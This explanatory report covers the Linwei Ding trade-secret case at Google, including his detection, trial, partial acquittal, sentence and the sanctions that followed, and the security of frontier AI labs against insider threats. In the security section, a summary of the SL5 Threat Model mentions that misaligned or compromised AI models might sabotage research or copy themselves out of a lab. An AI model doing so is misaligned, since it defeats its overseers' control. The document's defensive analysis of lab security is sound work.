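# The Linwei Ding trade-secret case and the debate over insider threats at US AI labs

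## What Ding took from Google and how he was caught

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon, is a Chinese software engineer who worked at Google from 2019 until the start of 2024. While there, he copied confidential documents about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account, and he joined one Chinese start-up and founded another without telling Google. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body tied to one. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts in August for lack of evidence that Ding had such intent or knowledge, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In September he sentenced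 Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

The case has since fuelled debate over how well companies that build advanced AI guard against insider threats, the risk that people misuse their authorised access to an organisation's systems. It has also fuelled debate over whether these companies should screen employees by nationality. Both debates depend a good deal on what Ding took and how long Google needed to notice.

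### The chips, the software and the documents

Engineers create a large AI model by training it, which means running an enormous volume of text, code, images and other data through specialised chips. A large model does not fit on one chip, so they link thousands and split the work into pieces that the chips handle at the same time. This can cut training from years to weeks, according to The Wire China (2026), whose reporter attended the trial.

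Google's data centres run on two kinds of chip. The company buys graphics processing units (GPUs) from an outside supplier and designs its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which it uses to train and run its own models, such as Gemini. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the expanded set of charges that went to trial, describes this arrangement. The chips sit in custom-built machines, which are held in racks connected by a network. Layers of software run the system, including a cluster management system that ranks waiting jobs and assigns them to chips, so that thousands of chips act as one supercomputer.

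Prosecutors charged Ding over documents about infrastructure, not over model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights, along with suitable software and hardware, can run the model. The documents might help someone build a machine to train a rival to Gemini, but they would not let them run Gemini itself.

The 2025 indictment sorts the alleged secrets into seven categories. Three concern TPUs:

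- the instruction sets and internal specifications of the chip's four main parts (its main processor, a second processor for a specialised kind of calculation, its link to memory and its link to other chips);
- the design, performance and operation of the chips and of the machines and systems that Google builds from them;
- the design of the software that manages a TPU, lets TPUs communicate and shares work among groups of them.

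Two more cover the equivalent technology for GPUs. Google does not make those chips, so the alleged secrets concern the machines built around them and the software that connects them. The last two concern the SmartNIC, a network card that takes over communication tasks from a server's central processor. One covers the design of a Google chip on the card, and the other covers its software.

Published figures for the number of files vary widely, mostly because they count different things at different dates. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), which charged only four counts of theft, put the number of files with confidential information at more than 500. The 2025 version raised this to more than 1,000 for the same account and dates, with no explanation for the increase. At trial the government gave a total of 1,255 documents running to about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse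 News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Both earlier figures were minimums, so the trial total does not contradict them. Prosecutors alleged that only 105 of the documents were trade secrets. The Wire China put these at 2,425 pages, which makes them about a twelfth of the documents and a sixth of the pages.

The defence disputed even those 105. In law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents failed every part of this test. At the opening of the trial, they told the jury that some of the technology was already public in Google's own patents and that one item labelled "Confidential" was a picture of a cartoon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China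 Espionage Trial* (2026). In closing, they added that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). That seems to conflict with the indictment, in which prosecutors had said that Google restricted the material to employees whose duties related to it.

The two sides' experts also disagreed about what a competitor could do with the documents. The government's witnesses testified that they would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years, Bloomberg Government reported. Steve Novak, for the defence, told the jury he found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate the system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. These positions are partly compatible, because design papers can save an engineering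 team years of work and still fall far short of a blueprint. The jury found that Ding had stolen trade secrets in all seven categories.

### From the first upload to the stage in Beijing

Ding finished college in Dalian in 2010, took a master's degree at the University of Southern California and worked for two American chip-design firms. Google hired him in 2019 to work on the software that makes GPUs run efficiently in its data centres, and the job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents on the data centres' hardware and software. His employment agreement barred him from using confidential information for anything but Google's benefit and from doing outside work directly related to Google's business.

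Ding was looking for other work by 2020, when he began exchanging messages with a recruiter in China, according to evidence described by The Wire China. Over the next two years, the recruiter put him in touch with six companies, without success. In April 2022, he was invited to talk to Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a startup that worked on data security and on training AI models with data held in many places. They spoke in May.

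Ding made his first upload, of 129 files, on 21 May 2022. According to the indictment, he copied material from Google's documents into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He did this again in each of the next two months, bringing the total to nearly 600 documents, 55 of them alleged trade secrets. His lawyers did not deny the copying, but said the files were personal notes he kept to retain what he had learned at work.

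In June, Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and stock. Ding accepted but kept his job at Google. In August, Yuan asked whether he knew Google's internal document library and suggested that he tell Rongshu's software team about it. Ding answered that it would be better to discuss it when he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that a person's knowledge no longer was after they left the job. The exchange helped the prosecution because it showed that Ding knew the documents were restricted. It also helped the defense, because he had put off the request and claimed a right to his know-how, not to the documents.

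Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023, and from December he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, and the two men's plans changed with the market. By February they were discussing buying a large number of Nvidia chips to build a supercomputer that could train a language model. In March they hired consultants to raise money for the project, which Yuan named Zhisuan, or "smart computing". They pitched a cluster management system and sought $5 million to $8 million. Several prominent venture firms heard the pitch in April and declined. One of them, Sinovation Ventures, asked for a more detailed technical explanation.

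In closing, prosecutors argued that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors wanted more technical detail, and a second batch of alleged secrets does date from the months when Zhisuan was taking shape. The defence answered that nothing connected the notes to the business. In a June 2026 order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he made the uploads.

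The uploads to this account stopped on 2 May 2023, according to the indictment. Ding had resigned from Rongshu in late April, and he and Yuan seem to have parted ways. On 30 May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator, as Zhisuan's chief executive. MiraclePlus was founded by Lu Qi, who once ran Microsoft's search engine, and it typically invests $300,000 in each company it admits for seven per cent of the shares.

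Prosecutors said the application involved more deception. Ding named a Google vice-president he had never met as a referee and gave an email address that he had set up himself. When MiraclePlus asked the supposed referee for a call, someone using that account agreed, and the next day Ding downloaded a voice-changing program. It is unclear whether the call took place. He also shared a demonstration video with MiraclePlus in which, prosecutors alleged, he explained technology that Google had built. MiraclePlus admitted him at the end of August, and he incorporated Shanghai Zhisuan Technology in October.

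Ding toured China that autumn looking for partners, and several he found had ties to the state. He told Lu that Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, would co-invest 10 million yuan, and would provide computing power and project support if Lu took part in the company in some form. He met officials of a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing. Zhisuan signed a cooperation agreement with a research institute at Southwest University of Science and Technology, under which they would apply together for national and provincial research projects.

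On 20 November he signed over the seven per cent stake to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for investment, and four days later he pitched Zhisuan to investors at the incubator's conference in Beijing. One slide presented him as one of fewer than ten people in the world able to build a computing platform of tens of thousands of "cards", or chips. In a company document that he circulated on 29 November, the plan for Google's platform was blunter: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". His list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker, and a think tank under China's industry ministry. (The State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to the incubator in October 2026, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported.)

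Around the start of December, Ding also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai. The Chinese government sponsors such programmes, which offer money or other support to people who bring expertise from abroad. He wrote that he would help China reach computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". Prosecutors quoted this line in the indictment and again after the verdict.

Prosecutors argued that the partners and the application proved Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state. But they traced his dealings with state-linked bodies to the autumn of 2023, months after the last of the uploads behind the theft counts, and Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer that he had the same intent in the spring, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

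Prosecutors also offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone or opened the files after uploading them, The Wire China reported. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell them. The closest thing to a disclosure in the trial record is the demonstration video, in which Ding talked about Google's technology, rather than the release of any of the 105 documents. However, taking trade secrets without authorisation is a crime even if they are never passed on, provided the thief intends someone other than the owner to profit and knows that the owner will be harmed.

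### Two inquiries in one month

Google first questioned Ding because of a different and much smaller upload. On 2 December 2023, while he was in China, he moved 66 files from Google's network to a second personal account, and the company's security staff noticed. Some of the files held information about Google employees, which made the investigators suspect that he was about to leave and recruit colleagues.

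Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, called Ding by video on 8 December, at nine in the morning in California and one in the morning where Ding was. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and Ding did not appear to be in the office. Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and had no other job and no plan to leave. He then signed what Google called a self-deletion affidavit, declaring that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently destroyed any non-public Google information on them. Fuller closed the matter without knowing about Rongshu, Zhisuan or the 14,000 pages in the first account.

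Ding did not delete those pages. Less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer, according to the trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He resigned on 26 December, so the download came after the signed statement. On 14 December he had booked a one-way flight from San Francisco to Beijing for 7 January.

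The second inquiry began on or about 29 December, when someone outside the company, whose identity is not public, told Google about the pitch in Beijing. Google suspended Ding's network access within about an hour, searched his activity history and found the uploads of 2022 and 2023, the first of them made nineteen months earlier. Security staff also reviewed camera footage from the entrance to his building and saw his intern scan his badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, when he was in China. She told the court that he had asked her to do it but had not said that he was travelling to raise money for a start-up.

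The morning after Google cut off his access, Ding came to the campus on a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in. According to his laptop's logs, thousands of PDF files were then deleted and the voice-changing program was removed before Google locked the machine remotely. Google collected the laptop and his phone from his home on 4 January 2024 and referred the case to the FBI the next day.

At about six in the morning on Saturday 6 January, two days before Ding's flight, 18 officers and agents came to his house with a search warrant, broke down the door with a battering ram and handcuffed him. They detained him for more than three hours, questioned him in a car and seized his devices and passport. Chhabria later barred the prosecution from using Ding's answers because the agents had not read him his rights, but allowed the evidence from the devices, according to the US District Court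 for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* (2025).

A second warrant, on 13 January, covered Ding's two personal accounts, and agents found the files in the first. A grand jury indicted him on 5 March 2024, and he was arrested the next day, as Law360's *USA v. Ding* noted.

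## The prosecution, from fourteen guilty verdicts to a one-year sentence

The first indictment, in March 2024, charged Ding with four counts of theft of trade secrets. In February 2025 prosecutors obtained a new indictment with fourteen counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of alleged secrets. Each pair of counts charged the same conduct under neighbouring sections of federal law, which differ mainly in the intent they require.

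### Two crimes, one set of documents

| | Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832) | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Taking, copying, uploading or downloading a trade secret without authorisation, or possessing one while knowing that someone stole it | The same |
| Who is to benefit | Anyone other than the owner, economically | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent, in any way |
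| State of mind about the benefit | Intent | Intent or knowledge |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know it will follow | Not an element |
| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

Economic espionage requires a foreign element and carries a heavier penalty than trade-secret theft, but unlike theft, it does not require prosecutors to show that the thief expected to harm the owner. A foreign instrumentality is a body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates.

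Ding's lawyers asked Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts before trial. They argued that the crime required a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft, that it required the thief to disclose the secrets, and that the indictment did not adequately allege an intent to benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria rejected all three arguments, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets for Chinese* (2025). He found that the text of section 1831 did not require sponsorship, and held that the word "espionage" in its title did not add that requirement. He also noted that Congress had required an economic benefit in section 1832 but only a "benefit" in section 1831, which he read to include reputational, strategic or tactical advantages. The crime therefore depended on the thief's intent or knowledge, whether or not anyone received the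 documents.

Chhabria was less sure about the evidence of Ding's intent. He accepted an internal memo, in which Zhisuan described marketing its services to public universities and municipal governments, as enough to let the charge go forward. But prosecutors also argued that Ding knew about China's AI policies and wanted to advance them. Chhabria thought it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state, rather than himself through an opportunity the state was providing. At a hearing in April 2025, he had said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, Law360 reported.

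### What the jury heard

The trial opened on 12 January 2026 and lasted 11 days. Casey Boome, for the government, told jurors that Ding was free to leave Google, start a business in China and even want China to succeed. Boome said Ding's crime was to build the business on technology he had stolen and then offer to help a foreign government build the same thing. Lora Krsulich, for the defence, replied that Ding might have been a bad employee but that being one is not a crime. She said prosecutors and Google were turning the company's employee rules into criminal law.

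Much of the defence concerned the documents. Besides pointing to Google's patents and the number of staff with access, Ding's lawyers said that some of the 105 documents had no confidentiality notice and that Google's labelling system made no sense, Bloomberg Government reported. Krsulich compared the information to a single piece of a complex puzzle and argued that its value came from the billions of dollars Google had put into its infrastructure.

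That comparison is a stronger response to the claim that Ding could have rebuilt Google's system than to the theft charge, since documents can be trade secrets even if they only save a rival some design work. Prosecutors called a computer science professor from MIT to show that the technology was valuable and not public. They also called a foreign policy expert to show that AI was a priority for the Chinese government, according to Law360. The foreign policy testimony was relevant to the theory of intent that Chhabria had doubted a year earlier.

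On the day of the search, Ding had told the FBI that the notes were for his own use, and his lawyers later told the jury the same. When an agent asked whether Google might see a Chinese start-up as a competitor, he answered that he "didn't think like that", according to The Wire China. Chhabria had excluded this interview, but on 14 January he warned the defence that he might admit it if they kept suggesting that Google and the government were colluding.

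In closing, Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo argued that prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended to use the documents for his company or for China, and that they were asking the jury to speculate. The jurors had to mark which of the 105 documents they considered trade secrets. On 29 January, they took about three hours to convict him on all fourteen counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Chhabria let Ding remain free until his sentencing.

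### Why the judge threw out the espionage verdicts

In February, Ding's lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial. A judge can acquit a defendant after a guilty verdict only if no rational jury could have convicted on the evidence. The lawyers also claimed that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Chhabria rejected that claim in June. On 29 June he upheld the theft convictions, because an intent to benefit Ding himself and Zhisuan was enough to convict under section 1832.

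Judge Chhabria ruled on the espionage counts on 20 August, after two hearings mostly about dates. Section 1831 requires the intent or knowledge to be present at the time of the theft. The government had told the jury that the uploads were the theft. But the uploads ended in spring 2023, and the government's evidence about state bodies dated from September to December. According to Courthouse News, Chhabria told prosecutors at the June hearing that they had never linked this later intent to the earlier theft.

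However, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023. If that was a theft in itself, he committed it after he had begun courting state bodies. Roland Chang, for the government, argued in May that the uploads and the download were "two separate instances of the same crime". Chhabria agreed that each upload could be a separate theft, because each involved new information. But he did not see how "moving the stuff he already stole to a different medium" could be another, according to Courthouse News. He added in June that prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as a theft. Fondo said they could have fixed this "with a few sentences".

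By then the government was describing the events differently. Molly Priedeman, another prosecutor, told Chhabria that the uploads and the download were part of a "continuing course of conduct", with the same secrets, scheme and goal. If Ding committed one crime that lasted until December 2023, intent he formed that autumn might be enough.

Section 1831 gives this argument some support. It lists downloading alongside uploading, and it also covers people who possess a secret they know is stolen, as Ding did all autumn. Prosecutors cited the possession clause in the indictment. But Chang told Chhabria that they had focused on the uploads and downloads, and a court cannot uphold a conviction on a theory that nobody put to the jury. The continuing-scheme argument might have succeeded if prosecutors had made it at trial, but it is much weaker as a way to save the verdict.

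Prosecutors also argued that jurors could infer Ding's earlier intent from what he did later. Boome said they could find that by May 2022 he was already planning to work with state bodies. Juries often reason this way, and a judge reviewing a verdict must read the evidence in its favour. But the theory fits poorly with Ding's activities during the uploads, when he discussed a job with Rongshu and later pitched to venture capital firms. He may have turned to the state only when those plans failed, and Chhabria called the government's inference "too great a leap".

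He also had doubts about the evidence from the autumn itself. He wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it trade secrets. The evidence suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He also used the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* took to describe the theft. Two lawyers, Adams and Brown, concluded in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026) that a defendant's ineptitude, like timing, can undermine proof of intent.

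This reasoning is easier to dispute than the point about dates. A government body that buys a computing platform benefits from having it, so Ding could have meant to profit from the state while knowing that it would benefit too. An inept person can also intend to help a government, even if a muddled plan makes the intention harder to prove. In 2025 Chhabria himself had accepted that a plan to serve government bodies could support the charge, although prosecutors then only had to allege the intent, whereas at trial they had to prove it. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* summarised the ruling as a failure to prove that Ding was "working for China". Section 1831 requires less than that, since someone can commit the crime without any contact with a foreign government.

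### How prosecutors fared in other cases

The closest comparison is with Xiaoqing Zheng, a former General Electric engineer who also sought partnerships and funding from Chinese government bodies. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, but on several other counts it acquitted him or could not agree, according to Midpage's *United States v. Zheng*. He received 24 months in prison. An appeals court affirmed his conviction in 2024 and, like Chhabria, held that prosecutors did not have to prove that a foreign government had coordinated the activity.

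Prosecutors did not charge Ding with conspiracy. Conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, so prosecutors can prove it from what the conspirators intended while working together, without tying that intent to a particular upload. The charge might not have helped much, because Ding and Yuan seem to have stopped working together months before the meetings with state bodies.

In July 2026, five weeks before Ding's acquittal, the same US attorney's office dropped a 15-year-old espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, and three of its subsidiaries. Prosecutors had accused the companies of stealing DuPont's secrets for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. The dismissal came days into a trial due to last a month, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026)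 reported that it was with prejudice, so prosecutors cannot bring the charges again. Pangang's tie to the Chinese state was never in doubt, whereas Ding's was, so the two failures have no obvious common cause.

Prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, under racketeering law, which does not require them to show that a foreign government would benefit. They streamlined the charges in April 2026, and the judge moved the trial from June to September, according to *Huawei's Long-Awaited NY RICO Trial Moved To Fall* (Bishop, 2026).

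### The sentence and the appeals

Ding still faced up to ten years on each of the seven theft counts, although courts typically let such terms run at the same time. Federal sentencing guidelines base the recommended range for theft largely on the size of the loss, and prosecutors used the loss they said Ding had intended. His lawyers answered that Google had lost nothing, that prosecutors could not show he meant to cause financial harm, and that the proper range was therefore zero to six months. They asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They also cited Chhabria's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up going.

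On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The prison term was about twice the top of the range the defence had proposed and a small fraction of the maximum. Chhabria also ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution, which suggests he did not accept the claim that Google had lost nothing.

Reports differ on the size of the fine. Miller, who covered the sentencing that evening for a specialist legal news service, reported $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reported $25,000. Miller's figure is more likely to be right, since Business Today is a general business outlet and its report has no byline.

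The missing day may have to do with immigration law. The Wire China noted that Ding has a green card, which he could lose because of his conviction. Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, a theft offence counts as an aggravated felony if the court imposes a term of at least a year, which makes deportation very hard to avoid. Ding's sentence is just under that threshold. He could have spent less time in prison on a sentence of a year and a day, because federal prisoners can earn time off for good conduct only on terms longer than a year. That makes an immigration motive plausible, but the length of the term does not prove that Chhabria had one. Ding might also face deportation on other grounds.

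Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, ABC News reported in October. The US constitution normally bars prosecutors from appealing an acquittal, but a jury had already convicted Ding, so an appeals court could restore the verdict without a second trial. Like Chhabria, the appeal judges must read the evidence in the jury's favour. If the government wins, Ding could be resentenced, with up to 15 years on each espionage count.

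### Sanctions under a different standard

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the incubator MiraclePlus, two of MiraclePlus's funds and a partnership that one of the funds owns, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. The government first used the Act in February 2026, against a Russian national and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

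The Act covers foreign persons who knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. Officials need not show that anyone meant to benefit a foreign government, so Ding's acquittal did not rule out using the Act. They must find that the theft poses a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy or the economy, but this requires neither a jury nor proof beyond reasonable doubt.

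The Act applies only to thefts on or after 5 January 2023, so the sanctions must be based on what Ding took from that date on, not on his 2022 uploads.

The penalties for the incubator's funds include a freeze on all property under US jurisdiction and a ban on transactions other than importing goods, according to OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury office that administers sanctions. Americans may not buy significant amounts of the funds' equity or debt. The office also issued a licence for winding down existing dealings with some of the sanctioned entities.

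The trial evidence supports the case against Zhisuan better than the case against its investor, MiraclePlus. The State Department cited MiraclePlus's stake in Zhisuan, but prosecutors had told the jury that Ding deceived the incubator with a fake reference. MiraclePlus advertised Ding's work at Google when it promoted the company, so it knew he had inside experience, but that does not show it knew he had stolen documents.

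China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" to the sanctions the next day and said they severely harmed the legitimate rights of Chinese businesses. It promised "necessary measures" but did not specify them. The ministry credited China's progress in AI to basic research, investment and open cooperation, and said this progress had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

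## What the case shows about security at AI labs

To convict Ding of theft, the jury had to accept that Google took reasonable measures to protect its documents. A company can meet this modest standard by making a real effort at secrecy, regardless of how well its measures work. Google could therefore meet it even though an employee had copied about 14,000 pages in less than a year.

### What each safeguard did

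The fullest list of Google's safeguards comes from prosecutors, who had to prove that the measures were reasonable and so had an incentive to present them favorably. In the 2025 indictment, the US Department of Justice described guards and badge readers, limits on who could open sensitive documents, monitoring of data transfers, logs of employees' activity, checks on their locations, and signed agreements backed by training.

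Google's access limits could not keep Ding out because he had legitimate access. Tighter limits might have reduced the loss, because he worked on GPU software and many of the stolen secrets concern TPUs. Google also authenticated every device and required two-factor authentication at login, but these measures guard against outsiders, and Ding was using his own account on a Google-issued laptop.

Google's monitoring caught Ding's December 2023 upload of 66 files within six days, but it had missed a larger upload earlier. The company's data loss prevention system covered "certain" transfers to and from the network. The way Ding copied the earlier files may explain some delay in finding them, but hardly a delay of nineteen months.

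Google's activity logs provided useful evidence, but it took an outside tip to prompt the company to search them. *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, noted that Google's measures had not prevented the theft but that its tracking gave investigators the evidence to bring charges. The brief was published before the acquittal, but its point about evidence holds for the theft counts.

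Google also compared where an employee badged in with where the employee's account connected, and a mismatch was supposed to alert the security team. Prosecutors did not say whether Ding's account connected to the network on the days when his intern scanned his badge, so the check may have failed or may have had nothing to compare. One of those days was 8 December, when Google's investigator questioned him. Security staff could have discovered the deception at once from the entrance camera footage, but they did not look at it until three weeks later. Google also automatically limited network access for staff travelling in China, yet Ding moved the 66 files from there.

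The agreements and training helped prosecutors show that Ding knew the rules, but did not stop him from breaking them. Neither did the self-deletion affidavit, which Google accepted even though its own logs could have contradicted it. *Malicious Insider Threat to Strategic Enterprises*, by the security company SentinelOne, also criticised Google's delayed response and noted that Ding's techniques were fairly unsophisticated.

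### Documents and model weights

Ding took documents, and much of the concern about AI labs is about weights. The two differ in ways that matter for security.

| | Design documents and know-how | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 14,000 pages in Ding's case; a few sentences for some ideas | About two terabytes for a trillion weights stored at two bytes each |
| Who needs access | Many engineers, in their daily work | Mainly the servers that run the model; few people need a copy |
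| What a thief can do | Save design work, given enough chips, data and skilled engineers | Run or adapt the model at once, given suitable software and hardware |
| Defences that fit best | Dividing information between teams, monitoring staff activity, checks when people leave | Central storage, approval by two people, limits on outgoing data |

Size makes the clearest difference to how easily a lab can stop a theft. If a lab caps outgoing traffic from its servers at 100 megabits a second, copying two terabytes takes about 44 hours, which gives security staff time to intervene. The same cap would barely delay someone copying a collection of PDF files, and it would not stop an engineer from leaving with an idea they remember.

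Labs can also confine weights to their servers, whereas technical know-how is spread across laptops, shared documents, conversations and people's memories, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND. However, a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

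Stolen weights are useful sooner, but know-how can be useful for longer, because a lab can apply a better training method to every model it builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that the thief needs resources to use the know-how. Ding had few, and some of his documents described a chip that a start-up seeking $5 million to $8 million could hardly have manufactured.

Some commentators treat the case as a warning about the theft of model weights. SentinelOne wrote that frontier labs must catch up with the threat immediately. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that Ding's arrest was probably "the tip of the iceberg" in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He described the stolen material as "key AI code", although prosecutors charged Ding over specifications and design documents.

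The inference partly holds, because a lab that records everything but reviews little of it could also miss a theft of weights, and a false declaration can hide any kind of file. Aschenbrenner also thought Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, perhaps had the best security of any lab, so a failure at Google is a bad sign for the others. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that had studied lab security, told The Washington Times (2024) that security was "far lower" at smaller labs. Google DeepMind responded that it takes security seriously.

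Prosecutors never accused Ding of trying to take model weights, so the case did not test the controls around them. The large uploads, which ended in May 2023, are evidence of how Google protected documents then, but much weaker evidence of how any lab protects weights now.

### RAND's levels and the labs' own standards

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines the five levels usually used to rate lab security. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a lab could probably stop.

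| Level | Attacker | Approximate scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but significant access |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups on standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
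| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Ding falls under level 3. He had nothing like a syndicate's budget or skills, but Nevo and colleagues grouped insiders with syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment. An employee whom a foreign intelligence service had trained and placed in the company would be harder to defend against and would belong at a higher level.

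Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the levels from weights to know-how in July 2026. They drew on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts, who considered the most serious threat to be human approaches, such as bribery or drawing secrets out in conversation. The report lists 44 routes of attack, six of them new, including the risk from former employees. It uses the 2025 indictment of Ding as an example of that risk, but the case fits only loosely. Ding copied the files while Google still employed him, and many of his documents described computing hardware, which the report excludes from its definition of know-how.

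The recommended measures for reaching level 3 for know-how are formal labels for sensitive documents, separate compartments for different projects, software that detects unusual behaviour by staff, and systems that block data from leaving. Google already had some of these. According to prosecutors, it monitored transfers, and both automated tools and human analysts reviewed login and badge-scan data. These systems are evidently not enough if nobody follows up on what they record.

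The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls meant to protect labs against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029, starting with buildings, hardware and staffing because these take years to arrange. Its *Threat Model* covers research and software as well as models. It also includes AI models as possible insider threats, since a misaligned or compromised model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab.

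The labs' own promises are narrower. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's scale and recommends levels 2 to 4 for its models, depending on how dangerous their abilities are. Level 2 does not cover insiders. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires security controls for models it rates as highly capable but does not tie them to a RAND level.

The third level of Anthropic's own scale, ASL-3, applies to models that could help unskilled people build weapons of mass destruction. In May 2025, the company amended its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard covers. An engineer with Ding's standing access to the machines that train and run models might fall within that exclusion. Anthropic does have measures that make an insider's task harder. It said the same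 month that it requires two people to authorise access to model weights and limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

### How much secrecy is worth

Aschenbrenner wants labs to protect their methods even sooner than their weights. He argues that an old model loses its value, while the methods for building much more powerful ones are being invented now. He estimated that keeping these methods secret could be worth as much to American labs as 10 to 100 times more computing power. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, he wrote, but probably only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. Labs could vet, separate and closely monitor them, he argued. He pointed to trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

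In June 2024 Aschenbrenner also predicted that labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. The Ding case is poor evidence for that prediction because Ding uploaded the files before it was made, the files concerned infrastructure, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he passed them to anyone.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' CEO Speaker Series in March 2025. He said that many of the industry's valuable methods were "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", and that people were surely trying to steal them and might be succeeding. He asked for more government help but gave no example of a theft. He also credited DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, with the kind of engineering innovation he had previously seen only from American companies. If Chinese engineers can find such methods themselves, secrecy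 will preserve American labs' lead for less time than Aschenbrenner supposes.

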